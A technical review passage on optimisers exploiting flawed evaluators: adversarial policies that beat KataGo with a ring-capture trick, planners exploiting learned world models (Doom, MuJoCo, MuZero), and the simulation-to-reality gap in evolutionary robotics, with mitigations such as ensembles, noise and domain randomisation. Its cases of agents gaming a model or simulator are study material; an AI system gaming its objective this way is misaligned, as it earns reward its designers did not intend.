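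Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on the patched program, with about 14 percent of KataGo's training computation, and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically rates its own chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. The adversary also beat the original KataGo without the patch:

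| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search protects KataGo, but the benefit grows slowly. About 2,400 times as many visits raised its win rate from 3 percent to 28 percent, and 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance.

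The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs, so it wins by exploiting a specific weakness in its opponent. Extra search didn't help it much. It did best with 128 to 600 visits per move, and more visits may have made it play worse.

KataGo improves slowly, probably because its search relies on the same network that misjudges the ring. Until the search tree includes the capture, the network rates most lines as winning, so searching more of them helps little. This is close to Berliner's horizon effect, with a learned evaluator in place of a piece count.

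Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, even when he gave the bot a nine-stone handicap, an enormous head start. In ordinary play, the machine is stronger. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, but with a two-stone head start (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). He chose that handicap because humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game", according to Son in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*.

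Other programs have weaknesses like KataGo's. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent against a copy of AlphaZero. The opponent won 90 percent of games when AlphaZero didn't search and 65 percent when AlphaZero used 800 visits. In a card game, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that two closely matched programs differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to exploit them, and attributes the difference to search. The comparison used only one training run for each program.

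### What the defences achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games, but after further training against the new networks, it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. For one of the others, in each of nine rounds they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The table shows how newly trained adversaries did against several networks. The second figure for December 2023 comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

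| KataGo network | Adversary's win rate with less search by KataGo | Adversary's win rate with more search by KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 47% at 4,096 visits | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023, with more such training | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 visits |

Each row uses a different adversary, so the rows don't show which network is safest. Within each row, the attack succeeds less often as KataGo searches more. But a low win rate at a large budget may only mean that the adversary in that row was too weak. Another adversary won 42 percent of games against the network from the nine rounds, even at 65,536 visits. Yet another won 56 percent at the same budget against KataGo's May 2024 network, whose training had included positions from earlier attacks.

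More search does increase the computation needed to develop an attack. The adversary in the last row of the table learned to win over 60 percent of games at 256 visits after 500 days of computation on one graphics processor. Reaching similar results at 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times as much computation, mostly because the training games became slower. At 4,096 visits, its win rate stopped improving at 4 percent.

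Training against known attacks had a limited effect. Each improved network in the nine rounds usually beat the adversaries it had trained against if it used at least 16 visits. But new adversaries found versions of the ring that differed in size, location and the stones inside it, differences that hardly matter to a human defender. One adversary found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This adversary won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but did less well against larger searches.

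The remaining defence replaced KataGo's neural network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and gradually combines them, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the original design might cause the weakness. The new program played at the level of top human players with 32,768 visits, but even with 65,536 it lost 78 percent of its games to a retrained adversary. Tseng and colleagues now suspect the training method, because a program that trains only against itself may never face an opponent that builds these rings, and so may not learn to judge them.

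## Controlled experiments on planning with learned models

A planner with a learned model can be wrong about what its actions will do, unlike KataGo, which searches with the exact rules of Go. Researchers usually test such planners in video games and physics simulators, which take the place of the real world. This lets them compare the reward a plan earns with the reward the model predicted. They can also replace the learned model with the game or simulator itself and see how much better the planner does.

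### A model in which the monsters stopped firing

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained a controller for a scene from the shooting game Doom inside a learned model of that scene. Monsters across the room shoot fireballs, and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and the task counts as solved when the average over 100 games is above 750. The method has four steps:

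1. Play 10,000 games with random actions and record the screens.
2. Train one network to compress each screen into a short list of numbers.
3. Train a second network, the world model, to predict the next list and whether the player is about to die.
4. Tune a small controller with an evolution strategy, which scores each candidate by how long it survives inside the world model.

In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from firing a single shot in some of the simulated games. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving. Nothing like this happens in the real game. The world model was approximate and could not keep track of the number of monsters. The controller also received the model's internal state as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. *World Models*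 (2018), an earlier version of the paper, adds that such policies usually fail in the real game because they lead to situations unlike the training data. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, describes the agent as optimising against "the quirks of a neural network".

The world model gives probabilities for what comes next, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the draws from them are. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in the real game. The figures after the ± signs measure how much the scores varied.

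| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller survived almost to the time limit inside the model but did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which scores 210. At a temperature of 1.15, it did better in the real game than in the model and beat the public leaderboard's best score of 820. At 1.30, its real score fell again, probably because the controller could learn less from such a random game.

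Randomness probably helps for the same reason that sticky actions defeated the Brute. At a low temperature, the model responds to the same movements almost identically each time, so a trick that extinguishes fireballs works reliably. At a higher temperature, the trick often fails, and the evolution strategy does better with controllers that dodge.

Each row's predicted score comes from a different version of the model, so the rows don't show how the five controllers would rank in a single simulator. But a developer who chose the temperature by predicted score would have picked 0.10, the worst setting. Finding the best setting required trials in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber did not vary the search budget, so the experiment shows how the gap depends on the model but not how it grows with more search.

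### Predicted and obtained reward

Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, measured the gap on five simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, spinning an object with a finger, catching a ball on a string in a cup, walking on two legs, and getting a humanoid to stand. For each task, their networks learned from 500 episodes recorded from a controller at five stages of its training. The planner, a form of the cross-entropy method, tried 200 or 500 action sequences each time it planned. The team tuned the planner's settings on the exact simulator and used the same settings with every learned model.

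On four of the tasks, the planner obtained only slightly less reward with a learned model than with the exact simulator. On the humanoid task, every learned model failed. The planner found actions that made the simulated humanoid float in mid-air, and it overestimated its reward at almost every time step. It often overestimated its reward on the other tasks too, but the most common difference between predicted and obtained reward was zero. With the exact simulator, the planner rarely overestimated its reward.

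The ball-and-cup task shows that a model can pass a test and still mislead a planner. The planner often failed by trying to move the ball through the bottom of the cup. The networks correctly predicted that the ball would bounce off the cup when the team gave them a fixed sequence of actions. But the planner compared hundreds of sequences at every step, and it found one for which the prediction failed. Punch's carbon model had the same weakness.

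Average prediction error was therefore a poor guide to how well a model would work for planning. Lutter and colleagues found two clear examples:

- They trained some networks to predict several steps ahead instead of one. Training on longer and longer sequences kept reducing the error, but the planner did best with networks trained on three to five steps. With very long sequences, its reward dropped on the finger and ball tasks.
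- On the ball task, the planner earned a high reward only when the model used coarse time steps of about 1/25 second. With steps of 1/50 second, the prediction error was about ten times smaller, but the planner did worse.

The team's explanation for the second result is that the task doesn't require the model to predict exactly where the ball goes after a bounce, as long as the model never lets the ball pass through the cup. An average over recorded movements gives little weight to that one requirement, but the planner may find a violation of it at any time step.

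A planner also runs into a model's errors when it pursues a goal for which the model has little training data. Lutter and colleagues trained models on recordings of a running robot and used them to plan walking. The planner earned an average reward of 921 out of 1,000 with the exact simulator, 840 with an ensemble of five networks that each predict a single next state, and 328 with an ensemble whose members predict a bell curve of possible next states.

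### When a better optimiser makes a worse plan

The planners described so far generate action sequences at random and keep the best. A more powerful method calculates how a small change to each action would affect the predicted reward, then adjusts all the actions at once to raise it. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, argue that such gradient-based planners are more likely to exploit a model's flaws because they optimise so well. They compare planning to an adversarial attack, in which someone alters a network's input to get the output they want.

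Their first example is a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. The task is to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour while keeping the pressure below 300 kilopascals. The team trained a model on data from conventional controllers and used a gradient-based planner to find valve settings. The plan changed the valves abruptly. When the team applied it to the reactor, the outcome was far from the model's prediction and the pressure went over the limit.

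The next experiment compared two optimisers on the same models: the cross-entropy method and Adam, a gradient method normally used to train neural networks. On the cart and pole, neither optimiser exploited the model, which was already accurate after a few episodes. On the half-cheetah, Adam exploited the model easily, and the cross-entropy method did so less. In a further test with half-cheetah models trained for 300 episodes, the cross-entropy method earned an average reward of 10,955, while Adam failed completely because its actions drove the simulator into unstable states.

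The number of actions in a plan helps explain the difference. The half-cheetah has six controlled joints, so a 30-step plan consists of 180 numbers, compared with 30 for the cart. Suppose the model's error changes at the same rate with each of the 180 numbers, rising with some and falling with others. The best of 500 random changes to the plan then raises the error about 3 times as much as a typical random change. A change of the same size in the worst direction raises it about 13 times as much (√180). A gradient method can calculate that direction, which random sampling would practically never find.

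This makes it harder to compare searches by the number of candidates. Adam considers few plans, but it builds each one using precise information about the model, including the model's errors. A search with a small budget can therefore exploit a model more than a large random search does.

### Larger budgets in MuZero

Tests of MuZero give the clearest evidence about the search budget, because researchers can change the number of simulations without retraining the networks. MuZero's model predicts only what the tree search needs: rewards, the value of each position and the moves the search is likely to favour. It doesn't predict what the board or screen will look like. The search checks which moves are legal only at the current position. Further down the tree, it can consider illegal moves or continue after the game has ended, so avoiding these errors depends on what the networks have learned.

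*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) compared MuZero with AlphaZero, which searches with the exact rules. In Go, both programs trained with 800 simulations per move, which took about 0.1 seconds, and then played with up to 10 seconds per move. MuZero kept up with AlphaZero across this range, so searching up to a hundred times longer did not expose model errors that noticeably weakened its play.

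On 57 Atari games, by contrast, MuZero trained with 50 simulations per search, and its average score rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, then stayed level or fell a little. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that this is because its model is less accurate for Atari than for Go. The score could also level off because MuZero's policy, the network that suggests moves, already played well with a single simulation, leaving little to gain from more search.

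Replacing the learned model with the exact simulator helps separate these explanations. Hamrick and colleagues did this for seven tasks, with ten trained programs for each. The programs used 10 to 50 simulations per move in training and up to 625 in testing. The table gives the rank correlation between the number of simulations and the reward, which ranges from −1 if reward always fell with more simulations to 1 if it always rose. Asterisks mark statistically significant correlations.

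| Task | Learned model | Exact simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (balancing a double pendulum) | 0.77* | 0.82* |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 0.72* | 0.95* |
| Humanoid | 0.32 | 0.48* |
| Cheetah | 0.25 | 0.76* |
| Hero (Atari) | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | −0.23 | 0.97* |
| Minipacman (a simplified Ms. Pacman) | −0.39* | 0.46* |

More simulations clearly helped on two tasks with the learned model and on six with the exact simulator. On Cheetah, Humanoid and the two Pacman games, errors in the learned model seem to have cancelled the benefit of extra search. The Ms. Pacman result overstates the effect of these errors, because the exact simulator contains information that a player can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

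The effects were mostly small. With 625 simulations in the learned model, the programs earned a median of 4.7 percentage points less than with their usual budget. Larger budgets with the exact simulator raised reward by a median of only about 2 points, although the score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that compounding model errors may explain the loss with the learned model. They measured the reward the programs earned but not the reward the search predicted, so their results can't be used to calculate how much the search overestimated the value of its plans.

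Minipacman was the only task on which extra search did significant harm. Its ghosts move partly at random, but MuZero's model predicts a single future for each sequence of moves. A long plan that depends on a ghost's exact position is therefore likely to fail, which may explain the result.

The damage was greater in unfamiliar situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained further programs on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, reward rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. With the exact simulator, reward rose further but began to fall at 3,125 simulations. The exact simulator thus allowed a much larger search, but too much search still lowered reward because the program relied on a value network and a policy that had not been trained on these mazes.

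Breadth-first search exposed the value network's errors even more clearly. It examines every move in turn, ignoring the policy's suggestions, and chooses the move that leads to the highest value found. Any amount of this search made reward collapse, even with the exact simulator. In Sokoban, looking at each of the five possible moves just once did much worse than following the policy without search. The value network had learned mainly from moves the policy favours, so it was less reliable for the others, and the optimizer's curse took effect with only five candidates.

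### How the policy protects the search

Breadth-first search failed where MuZero's own tree search did not, so the policy seems to do more than save time. MuZero gives each move the score

predicted value + c × P × √(visits to the position) / (1 + visits to the move),

where P is the probability that the policy assigns to the move, and c starts at 1.25 and grows slowly with the number of visits. Suppose the policy gives a familiar move a probability of 50 percent and an odd one 1 percent. The familiar move has a predicted value of 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the odd move counts as 0 until the search has tried it. After 50 visits to the position, the odd move scores only 0.09, so the search ignores it. It first tries the odd move after roughly 3,300 visits, when the second term has grown to about 0.8. If the model happens to overrate the odd move, a search with 50 simulations will never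 find out, but a search with 10,000 will.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested whether the model is less accurate for moves to which the policy assigns low probability. They trained 30 MuZero programs each for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 for the Atari game Breakout. From each sampled state, they went through every action sequence of a fixed length, eight steps in Cart Pole and four in the other games, and compared the reward the model predicted with the reward the sequence earned. The less likely a program was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be.

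Early models from Cart Pole and Lunar Lander also made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the same program learned later. He and colleagues note that a deeper search cannot find a good policy if the model's estimate of its value is too low.

They then ran tree searches under four conditions, with either the learned model or the exact one, and either with the policy's guidance or with equal weight on every move. To isolate the model's contribution, they replaced the value network with random play inside the model. The results without guidance were poor:

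- In Cart Pole, search with the learned model worked to some extent but did much worse than search with the exact model.
- In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely.

With guidance and enough simulations, search in the learned model improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than search in the exact model did. In Breakout, search in the learned model never beat the policy alone.

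In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, removing the policy's guidance also hurt performance more with the learned model than with the exact one. With the exact model, extra simulations soon made up for the missing guidance, as one would expect if guidance only saves time. With the learned model, the gap between guided and unguided search did not shrink quickly. When He and colleagues looked into the reason in Cart Pole, they found that guided searches stayed closer to the policy's usual moves and had smaller prediction errors.

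The policy thus works much like the quantilizer's base distribution or the KL penalty in language-model training, since all three keep the search near familiar behaviour. As with the other two, the drawback is that a search that stays close to the policy can improve on it only a little. He and colleagues suspect that much of MuZero's success comes from how its model helps the networks represent values and policies, rather than from planning.

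### Deeper trees and longer plans

To isolate the effect of depth, Hamrick and colleagues limited how deep the search tree could grow during training while keeping the number of simulations fixed. They then measured how well the resulting policy played without search.

In 9×9 Go, deeper trees produced much better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.96 between depth and reward. Deeper trees also helped in Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.59. In Minipacman, they almost always made the policy worse, with a correlation of −0.88. The other three tasks showed no clear effect. Even in Go and Sokoban, a tree only two steps deep gave reasonable results.

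Long horizons can be more harmful for planners that optimise a whole action sequence. The planner in *HaM-World* did best when it planned 6 to 14 steps ahead. At 20 steps, it lost between 8.8 and 85.8 percent of its reward on three of four tasks. Experiments by Jiang and colleagues also found a decline beyond some horizon, and the safe horizon gives a reason to expect one. The wide range of losses also shows why no single horizon suits every task.

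Another way to limit compounding errors is to keep simulated runs short. Model-based policy optimization (MBPO), a method by Janner and colleagues, uses a learned model to generate extra training data for a policy. Hamrick and colleagues cite the MBPO work as evidence that long simulated runs can hurt performance, and contrast it with MuZero, which improved with deeper search. Their own results suggest that both findings can be right, because the effect of depth differed greatly between Go and Minipacman.

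### Averaging and penalising uncertain predictions

Many planners use an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data but starting from different random weights. PETS, a method by Chua and colleagues, averages the rewards that the networks predict. A plan that exploits model errors can then score far above the others only if more than one network overestimates its reward.

Lutter and colleagues found that an ensemble doubled the reward on the ball task when each network predicted a single next state, but added at most 20 percent on the other tasks. Networks that predicted a range of next states benefited more. With both kinds of network, using more than five members brought little further improvement. The researchers conclude that ensembles are not enough to prevent model exploitation. The humanoid still floated even though all their planners for it used ensembles.

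Even when a planner averages the predictions of several networks, one network's error can lead it to choose a worse plan. Suppose four of five networks predict a reward of 10 for a plan and the fifth wrongly predicts 100. The average is 28, so this plan beats one for which all five correctly predict 20. A planner could instead subtract the standard deviation of the five predictions, which is 36 for the first plan and 0 for the second. The first plan's score then falls to −8, and the planner picks the second. Lutter and colleagues describe two methods for learning from a fixed set of recordings, MOReL and MOPO, which similarly subtract a penalty from the reward in states where the model is uncertain. Neither averaging nor a penalty helps when all the networks make the same mistake, which could well happen because they learn from the same data.

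### Penalising unfamiliar plans

Boney and colleagues instead penalise plans that look unlike the recordings. They train a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove random noise added to recorded movements. The network then denoises each short piece of a new plan, and the planner subtracts a penalty proportional to the square of the resulting change from the plan's score.

This works because the best possible denoiser moves its input towards more common values. If σ² is the variance of the noise and p is the probability density of the noisy recordings, it changes an input x by

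σ² × (the gradient of log p at x).

Suppose a joint's speed follows a standard normal distribution in the recordings and the noise has a variance of 0.25. The denoiser then shifts every value one fifth of the way towards the average. It moves a speed of 1 by 0.2 and a speed of 5 by 1.0. Because the penalty is the square of the shift, it is 25 times as large for the unusual speed.

In *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019) point out that the size of this correction doesn't strictly measure how unusual a movement is. For example, a movement halfway between two equally common gaits might need no correction even if it never occurs in the recordings, because the pulls towards the two gaits cancel out. They therefore trained a network to estimate how improbable each change of state is and used that estimate as the penalty. The table compares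 the methods on the half-cheetah, all with the same kind of pre-trained models.

| Optimiser | Penalty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | None | 10,955 ± 2,865 |
| Cross-entropy method | Denoising | 12,967 ± 3,216 |
| Cross-entropy method | Improbability | 13,052 ± 2,814 |
| Adam | None | Failed |
| Adam | Denoising | 12,796 ± 2,716 |

The penalty helped the stronger optimiser most, taking it from complete failure to a better result than the unpenalised cross-entropy method. The improvement of 18 to 19 percent for the cross-entropy method is less certain, because rewards varied widely and the denoising comparison used only three trained models with five episodes each. The difference between the two kinds of penalty is far too small to rank them. Neither penalty helped on the tasks with few actions to control, where the planner had not exploited the model to begin with.

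The improbability penalty also discourages exploration. A planner using it learned from scratch to make a half-cheetah run well after about 17 minutes of simulated experience. PETS and model-free methods overtook it later in training, which Boney and colleagues attribute to its lack of exploration. The policy restrictions in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* involve a similar trade-off.

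### Adding noise during training

A learned model's predictions can also drift into physically impossible states. In recordings of a walking robot, for instance, the shin never changes length. A small prediction error can make the predicted shin slightly longer, and the training data contains no examples of what such a robot would do next. The model's further predictions are then more or less arbitrary, and Lutter and colleagues report that planners commonly exploit them.

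To counter this, they added noise to the network's input states during training, but still trained it to predict the real next state. The network learned to return from slightly impossible states to possible ones. For models that predicted a range of next states, the noise greatly improved reward on the walking and ball tasks, and the planner could not solve the ball task without it. Models that predicted a single next state did well without noise if they were trained to predict several steps ahead. Too much noise lowered the reward sharply.

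### Replanning

Lutter and colleagues also made the planner replan less often, to test how much model-predictive control gains from frequent measurements and replanning. On the ball and walking tasks, this greatly reduced reward with models that predicted a range of next states, but hardly affected it with models that predicted a single one.

Replanning less often also reduces the total number of action sequences the planner considers, so the experiment changed both the search budget and the flow of information from the simulator. Reward still fell on these tasks, which suggests that the missing measurements mattered more than any protection the smaller search provided.

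Frequent replanning can also make exploitation worse. To save time, a planner often starts each new search from the plan it found at the previous time step. Boney and colleagues point out that this effectively adds rounds of optimisation per action, and that it made the half-cheetah planner exploit its model more. The planner corrects its estimate of where the robot is at every step, but it keeps refining a plan that may depend on the same model error.

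## Transfer tests: solutions tried outside the simulator or test suite

A transfer test uses the real world, whereas the experiments on learned models used a game or physics simulator in its place. Engineers optimise a controller in a simulator, load the best one onto a physical robot and measure how well it does the same task. Roboticists call the difference between simulation and reality the reality gap. Nobody could test Sims's twitching swimmers this way, because they had no physical bodies. Programmers can run a similar test on software by searching for a program that passes a set of tests, then checking by other means whether it is correct.

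### What the difference in scores measures

Suppose a gait covers 12 metres in the simulator and 6 metres on a real floor. Part of the 6-metre gap may be due to luck rather than an exploited flaw, because many simulations start the robot from random positions, and the search favours candidates that happened to get easy ones. Running the gait again in the simulator removes the effect of this luck. If it now covers 11 metres, luck accounted for 1 metre of the gap.

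The simulator may also overestimate how far every gait travels, for example because it leaves out friction in the joints. Engineers can estimate this general error by testing a gait that nobody optimised. If a simple hand-written gait covers 5 metres in the simulator and 4 on the floor, the general error is about 1 metre. The remaining 4 metres of the optimised gait's shortfall arise because the search picked a gait whose distance the simulator overestimates more than most.

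Few researchers have made this comparison at several search budgets with physical robots.

### How much noise a simulator needs

The Khepera is a wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across, with eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, built a simulator of it and fitted the equations to measurements of the real sensors and motors. They then evolved neural networks to avoid obstacles or drive towards a lamp. They ran the simulator with no random noise, with the amount they had measured on the robot, or with twice that amount.

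The team ran each combination of task and noise level five times, with 1,000 evaluations per run. They then loaded the resulting networks onto the robot and gave each network two marks out of 10, one for the quality of its behaviour in the simulator and one for how closely the robot reproduced that behaviour.

| Task | Noise in the simulator | Behaviour in the simulator | Match with the real robot |
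|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Avoiding obstacles | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Avoiding obstacles | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Driving towards a lamp | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Driving towards a lamp | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Driving towards a lamp | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The match was best at the measured noise level on both tasks. However, the researchers gave the marks by their own judgement, and those for individual runs overlapped, ranging from 6 to 10 with the measured noise and from 4 to 8 without noise.

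In the noiseless simulator, one network learned to turn the robot by exactly 90 degrees every time, which took it round the room forever. The network did not respond to objects on one side, but this did no harm as long as the robot kept to its route. The real robot's turns varied slightly, so it left the route and hit objects.

Too much noise led to a different exploit. One network used two light sensors to steer towards the lamp, with each sensor driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors received slightly too little light to drive the wheels. In the simulator with double noise, random fluctuations pushed both readings over the threshold now and then, and the robot moved forward. The real sensors fluctuated less, so the real robot jittered from side to side, hardly advanced, and occasionally backed into the wall behind it. The network scored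 7 out of 10 for its behaviour in the simulator, but only 2 for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched it.

The extra noise here was itself a simulator flaw, and the evolved solutions exploited it. In the Doom experiment, by contrast, added randomness made it harder for controllers to exploit the world model.

### Changing the simulator between trials

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, argues that evolution could exploit the extra noise because it was present in every trial. He proposes a way of building simulators that leaves a search nothing false to rely on:

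1. List the facts about the robot and its surroundings that the task requires, and model them at least roughly.
2. Identify everything else in the simulator that a controller could use but that has no basis in reality. Change it at random from one trial to the next, so much that no controller can depend on it.
3. Vary the modelled facts slightly as well, so that successful controllers tolerate errors in them.

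Roboticists now call such random changes domain randomisation.

Jakobi tested the method on a memory task in which a Khepera robot drives down a corridor, passes a light on its left or right, and has to turn towards that side at a T-junction. His simulator contained no T-junction. The simulated robot travelled down a straight corridor, then the program turned it by 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of a second one. This substitute was accurate except near the junction, where the simulated robot had a solid wall behind it and the real robot had an opening. When a sensor pointed at that stretch of wall, the program set its readings to high, low or random values, depending on the trial. The program also varied the corridors' size, the robot's starting direction, the motors and the sensitivity of the infrared sensors.

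The simulator took about 300 lines of code and ran roughly 1,000 generations in four hours. The same trials would have taken a real robot more than 17 months. Jakobi tested a typical evolved network on the real robot 60 times, and the robot turned the right way every time. A third of these trials used a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulator. Even with 60 successes in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as about 5 percent.

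The search was long and the simulator crude, but the evolved controller worked on the real robot. A small calculation shows why random changes to the simulator can have this effect. Suppose one controller relies on readings from the wall behind it, scoring 100 when they suit it and 0 when they don't, while another ignores the wall and always scores 70. If the readings always suit the first controller, it outscores the second. If they vary randomly and suit it in a third of trials, it outscores the second a third of the time when each gets one trial, but only about 0.3 percent of the time when each gets ten, as in Jakobi's experiment.

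In his second experiment, a robot with a camera, suspended from a gantry, had to steer towards a white triangle and avoid a white square. Other researchers had earlier evolved controllers for this task directly on the robot, which took about 36 hours. Those controllers were about 80 percent reliable under certain lighting, but they failed completely when the laboratory switched on a set of flashing lamps. Evolution in the real world can therefore also produce solutions that depend on accidental features of the test.

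Jakobi first tried the same type of controller in his randomised simulator. Repeated runs failed to produce a reliable one, so he switched to another type. The new controllers did the task robustly on the real robot. Neither of his experiments included a comparison group evolved without the random changes, so they don't show how much those changes contributed.

### Simulation optimization bias

An engineer who randomises a simulator has to decide how many versions of it to use. Let J(θ, ξ) be the score of controller θ in a simulator with settings ξ, such as the friction of the floor. The engineer wants the controller with the best average over all plausible settings, but can only try n settings drawn at random. The search therefore maximises the average over this sample:

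Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) × [ J(θ, ξ₁) + … + J(θ, ξₙ) ].

The winner's average is usually higher than any controller could achieve over all plausible settings. The expected difference is the simulation optimization bias:

E[ max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max over θ of E[ J(θ, ξ) ].

This is a form of the optimizer's curse. It is never negative because the second term equals the expected score on the sample of the controller that is best over all settings, and the search selects a controller that scores at least as well on that sample.

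The bias also never grows as the number of settings, n, increases. A controller's average score over n + 1 settings equals the mean of the n + 1 averages found by leaving out each setting in turn. A single controller can't do better on average across these smaller samples than the best controller for each one.

Suppose half of all floors are slippery and half are rough. Gait A covers 10 metres on slippery floors and 4 on rough ones, gait B does the reverse, and gait C covers 8 metres on both. C is the best choice, since A and B average 7. A search that tests the gaits on one random floor always picks A or B and predicts 10 metres, which is 2 metres more than C's true average. This bias averages 1 metre with two floors and about 0.15 metres with ten. The chance of picking A or B falls from 100 percent with one floor to 50 percent with two, 34 percent with ten and about 0.1 percent with a hundred.

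A search that considers more controllers generally needs to test them in more settings, because it is more likely to find one that works well only on the sampled floors. If gait C were the only candidate, one floor would be enough.

Engineers can use the bias to decide when to stop optimising. They draw several fresh samples of settings, search again for the best controller on each, and measure how much it beats the current winner on that sample. Because each new controller is fitted to its own sample, this margin on average overstates how far the winner falls short of the best possible controller, provided the new searches work well. If the margin is still small, they can stop. Otherwise they add settings and optimise again.

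This rule covers only conditions that the simulator can represent. If the real floor is carpeted and no simulator setting resembles carpet, the robot can still trip even if the bias shrinks to zero.

### Overdesign in robot swarms

Training a neural network for too long usually makes it worse on new examples, even as it keeps improving on the training examples. Programmers often guard against this with early stopping, which means halting the training when performance on separate examples starts to decline. In *Observing the Effects of Overdesign in the Automatic Design of Control Software*, Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues (2016) tested whether a similar problem, which they call overdesign, occurs when a search designs control software for robots. If it does, a long search should keep raising the score in the simulator, while the score on real robots should peak and then fall.

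Their experiment used 20 e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots, in a twelve-sided arena of 4.91 square metres. The floor had two black circles, each 70 centimetres across. The robots started at random positions and had four minutes to gather on one of the circles. The score was the share of the 20 robots on the fuller circle at the end, so 14 on one circle and 3 on the other gave 0.7.

All the robots ran copies of one neural network, which used 50 adjustable parameters to turn 24 sensor inputs into two wheel speeds. The search method, EvoStick, is a plain evolutionary algorithm. In every generation, it tested 100 networks in 10 simulated runs each, kept the best 20 unchanged, and replaced the other 80 with mutated copies of those 20.

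The team ran this search 30 times, for 256 generations each, and saved the best network after generations 4, 16, 64 and 256. One generation takes 1,000 simulated runs, so the search budgets were 4,000, 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 runs. The team then tested each of the 120 saved networks once more in the simulator and once on the real robots. An overhead tracking system computed the real scores and guided the robots to their random starting positions, which limited the influence of human judgement. In total, the searches simulated about 58 years of swarm activity, and the real trials lasted 8 hours.

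As predicted, the average score in the simulator rose from generation 64 to generation 256, while the average score on the real robots fell. The team retested every network in the simulator, so lucky starting positions during the search can't explain the difference.

Birattari and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the changes could be due to chance. The test compares the performance of the networks from generations 64 and 256 in each of the 30 searches, ranks the differences by size, and measures whether the increases outweigh the decreases. Both the rise in the simulator and the fall in reality were significant at the 95 percent level.

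This is much better evidence on search budgets than the Q*bert experiment, which had three runs per budget. It also measured the true value directly, which most of the case reports did not. But several things limit what follows from it:

- Significance concerns the direction of a change. A real score that fell slightly would be a much smaller problem than one that collapsed.
- The paper presents the test as a way to confirm a trend visible in the curves. The team may therefore have chosen the interval after seeing the data, which would make the evidence somewhat weaker than the 95 percent level suggests.
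- Four budgets can't locate the peak precisely. If the real score was highest at generation 64, the best stopping point could be anywhere between generations 16 and 256.
- The experiment covered one search method and one task, and Birattari and colleagues call the results preliminary.

Such a decline doesn't occur in the simple model with normal errors, where the winner's true value keeps rising with the number of candidates. It probably occurs here because EvoStick builds each generation on the last. Early mutations can improve the robots' general behaviour, which helps both in simulation and in reality. Once those improvements run out, later mutations may improve simulated performance by adapting the network to details of the simulator, while making real performance worse.

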